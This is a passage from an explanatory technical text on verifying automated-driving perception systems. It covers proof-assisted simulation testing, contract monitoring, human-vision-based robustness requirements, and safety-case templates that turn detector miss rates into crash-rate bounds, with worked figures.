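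The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Old results keep their full weight, so the estimates respond slowly if the detector gets worse. Field data also require a way to find misses, such as human labelling or a better sensor, because a pedestrian whom no sensor detects leaves no record.

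### Combining tests with proofs

Engineers can reduce testing by proving part of the argument. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by simulation, proof or assumption. In its car example, an automatic emergency braking system uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median must be too.

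The researchers proved this step in Lean, a proof-checking language. It covers 35% of the scenarios, which let the tool spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. The tool then combined the results:

1. After eight hours of simulation, the distance was accurate in at least 95.59% of runs, with 99.9% confidence.
2. The researchers assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, also with 99.9% confidence.
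3. In the worst case, distance errors and brake failures never occur in the same run, so their probabilities add up to 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%.
4. The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%.

Spreading the same eight hours over all scenarios, without the manufacturer guarantees, gave only 91.55%.

The improvement depends on the sensors meeting those guarantees. Tests over all scenarios found an inaccurate distance in 6.1% of valid runs. Tests of only the uncovered 65% of scenarios imply an overall rate of 3.6% if the covered scenarios never fail. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the simulated sensors may not have met the guarantees that the proof assumed.

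The tool's other example, a drone flying along a wall, had no failures, so the formula for tests without a miss applies directly. With 99.9% confidence, 1,752 successful runs show a success rate of at least 99.61%. When assumptions and proofs covered 53% of the scenarios, the same simulation time raised this lower bound to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues point out that after a change, engineers need to recheck only the affected components. Their guarantees apply to the simulated systems and do not yet account for how real systems differ.

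Testing components alongside the whole vehicle can also reveal a bad requirement. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta monitor separate contracts for perception and control while a simulated car drives on a highway. If perception violates its contract but the car doesn't crash, perception may be faulty without having caused harm this time, or the contract may be too strict. If the car crashes although every component meets its contract, the model contains a mistake or doesn't match the simulation. If a detector meets its derived detection rate and the simulated car still crashes, that rate needs the same scrutiny.

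### Requirements from human vision

Engineers can also set a requirement without modelling the car. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its requirements on human vision. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the software's.

An image quality score called visual information fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy, is used to measure the size of a change. The visual change is 1 minus this score, or zero if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. For artificial frost, the resulting limit was a visual change of 0.84. Up to that limit, the software must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. A separate limit of 0.91 applies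 to giving the same answer before and after frost is added, whether or not that answer is correct.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers against such requirements and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. Human experiments take time, but engineers can reuse the results for similar changes. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), testing whether people could tell two kinds of change apart took 5 minutes, compared with about 5.5 hours for a full set of experiments. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) similarly leaves out distortions, such as an upside-down road, that could prevent even a human from choosing a valid driving command.

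A requirement based on human vision can't show that a detector is good enough for a particular car. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear images and 60% in frosty ones would pass, even if the car needs 95.7%. The requirement doesn't account for the car's speed or controller, and it applies to single images, so it doesn't limit how long a detector can keep missing a pedestrian.

A requirement based on human vision can extend a derived requirement to more conditions. If a detector finds 95.7% of pedestrians in clear images, and frost that people can still see through doesn't lower that rate, it also meets the requirement in that frost. This works only if the artificial frost resembles real frost. Hu and colleagues tested image classification, so engineers would need new experiments on finding pedestrians in a street scene. They would also need another source of requirements for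 conditions in which people see badly. In darkness or dense fog, a detector could match human vision and still miss many pedestrians the car must avoid.

### Linking the detector to the safety case

A safety case for the whole car has to include an explanation of why the detector's measured performance is good enough. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that existing safety cases left this out. It cites a template whose example claims are that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them, but the template does not connect the two figures.

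One template starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among hazardous scenarios. The crash probability for each scenario is the product of how often the scenario occurs, how likely a dangerous series of errors is in that scenario, and how likely a crash is after such a series. Engineers then split the error probability by conditions such as weather or crowding until they reach miss rates they can measure in single frames.

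The worked example is a car with a PointPillars detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. As in the earlier tracking example, a crash takes at least 14 misses. Salay and colleagues therefore count every approach with at least 14 misses in 55 frames as a crash. Using KITTI data and 99% confidence intervals, they calculated:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
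| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Largest share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the chances by the shares in the last row gives at most one crash per 10,000 approaches. If the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, the probability of a crash in any given frame is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. At 36,000 frames an hour, this allows one crash every 125 hours.

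Almost 90% of this bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector's measured miss rate was lower there, because the sample of crowded frames was small. The detector missed the car ahead in only three of them. If engineers tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the bound would be about nine times lower with the same detector. However, Salay and colleagues use an approximate confidence interval that works poorly with so few misses. The exact interval raises the upper bound on the miss rate in crowded scenes from 11.0% to 15.4%, which would allow one crash every eight hours.

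Engineers can also start from a tolerable crash rate and calculate the miss rate it allows. If they tolerate one crash of this kind in a million hours, at 80 approaches an hour, the formula allows a miss rate of about 3.8%. They could demonstrate that rate with 78 frames without a miss, while testing the crash rate directly would take three million hours. The difference comes from assuming that misses are independent.

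Salay and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector misses one stopped car in 10,000 this way, those cars alone would cause a crash every 125 hours. Showing that such cars are rarer than one in 10,000 would require tests with about 30,000 different stopped cars, and showing that they are rare enough for the million-hour target would require 240 million.

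### What to redo after a change

Because the template separates the detector's miss rates from the rest of the argument, a change doesn't always require a new safety case:

| Change | What engineers need to redo | What they can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained detector | Miss rates in each condition, and how long misses persist | List of scenarios, their frequencies and the test data |
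| New tracker, planner or braking system | Which series of misses cause a crash, and how often | Frame-by-frame results for situations that still occur |
| New roads, weather or speeds | Frequencies of scenarios and conditions, and tests in the new conditions | Results for conditions that stay the same |

If a team compares 50 versions of a detector on the same images and keeps the best, part of that version's advantage is probably luck, so the final check needs new images. Field data from an old detector also can't count as evidence for a new one, so a method that keeps running totals, such as CUBICS, would have to restart them when the detector changes.

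Some changes affect several rows of the table. For instance, if a planner avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, a better detector could lead it to use those roads again, changing how often the car meets each scenario. New operating conditions can also introduce unlisted hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and reserving part of the tolerated crash probability for the rest. That list describes crashes by human drivers, so engineers still have to look for situations that people handle easily but a detector doesn't.
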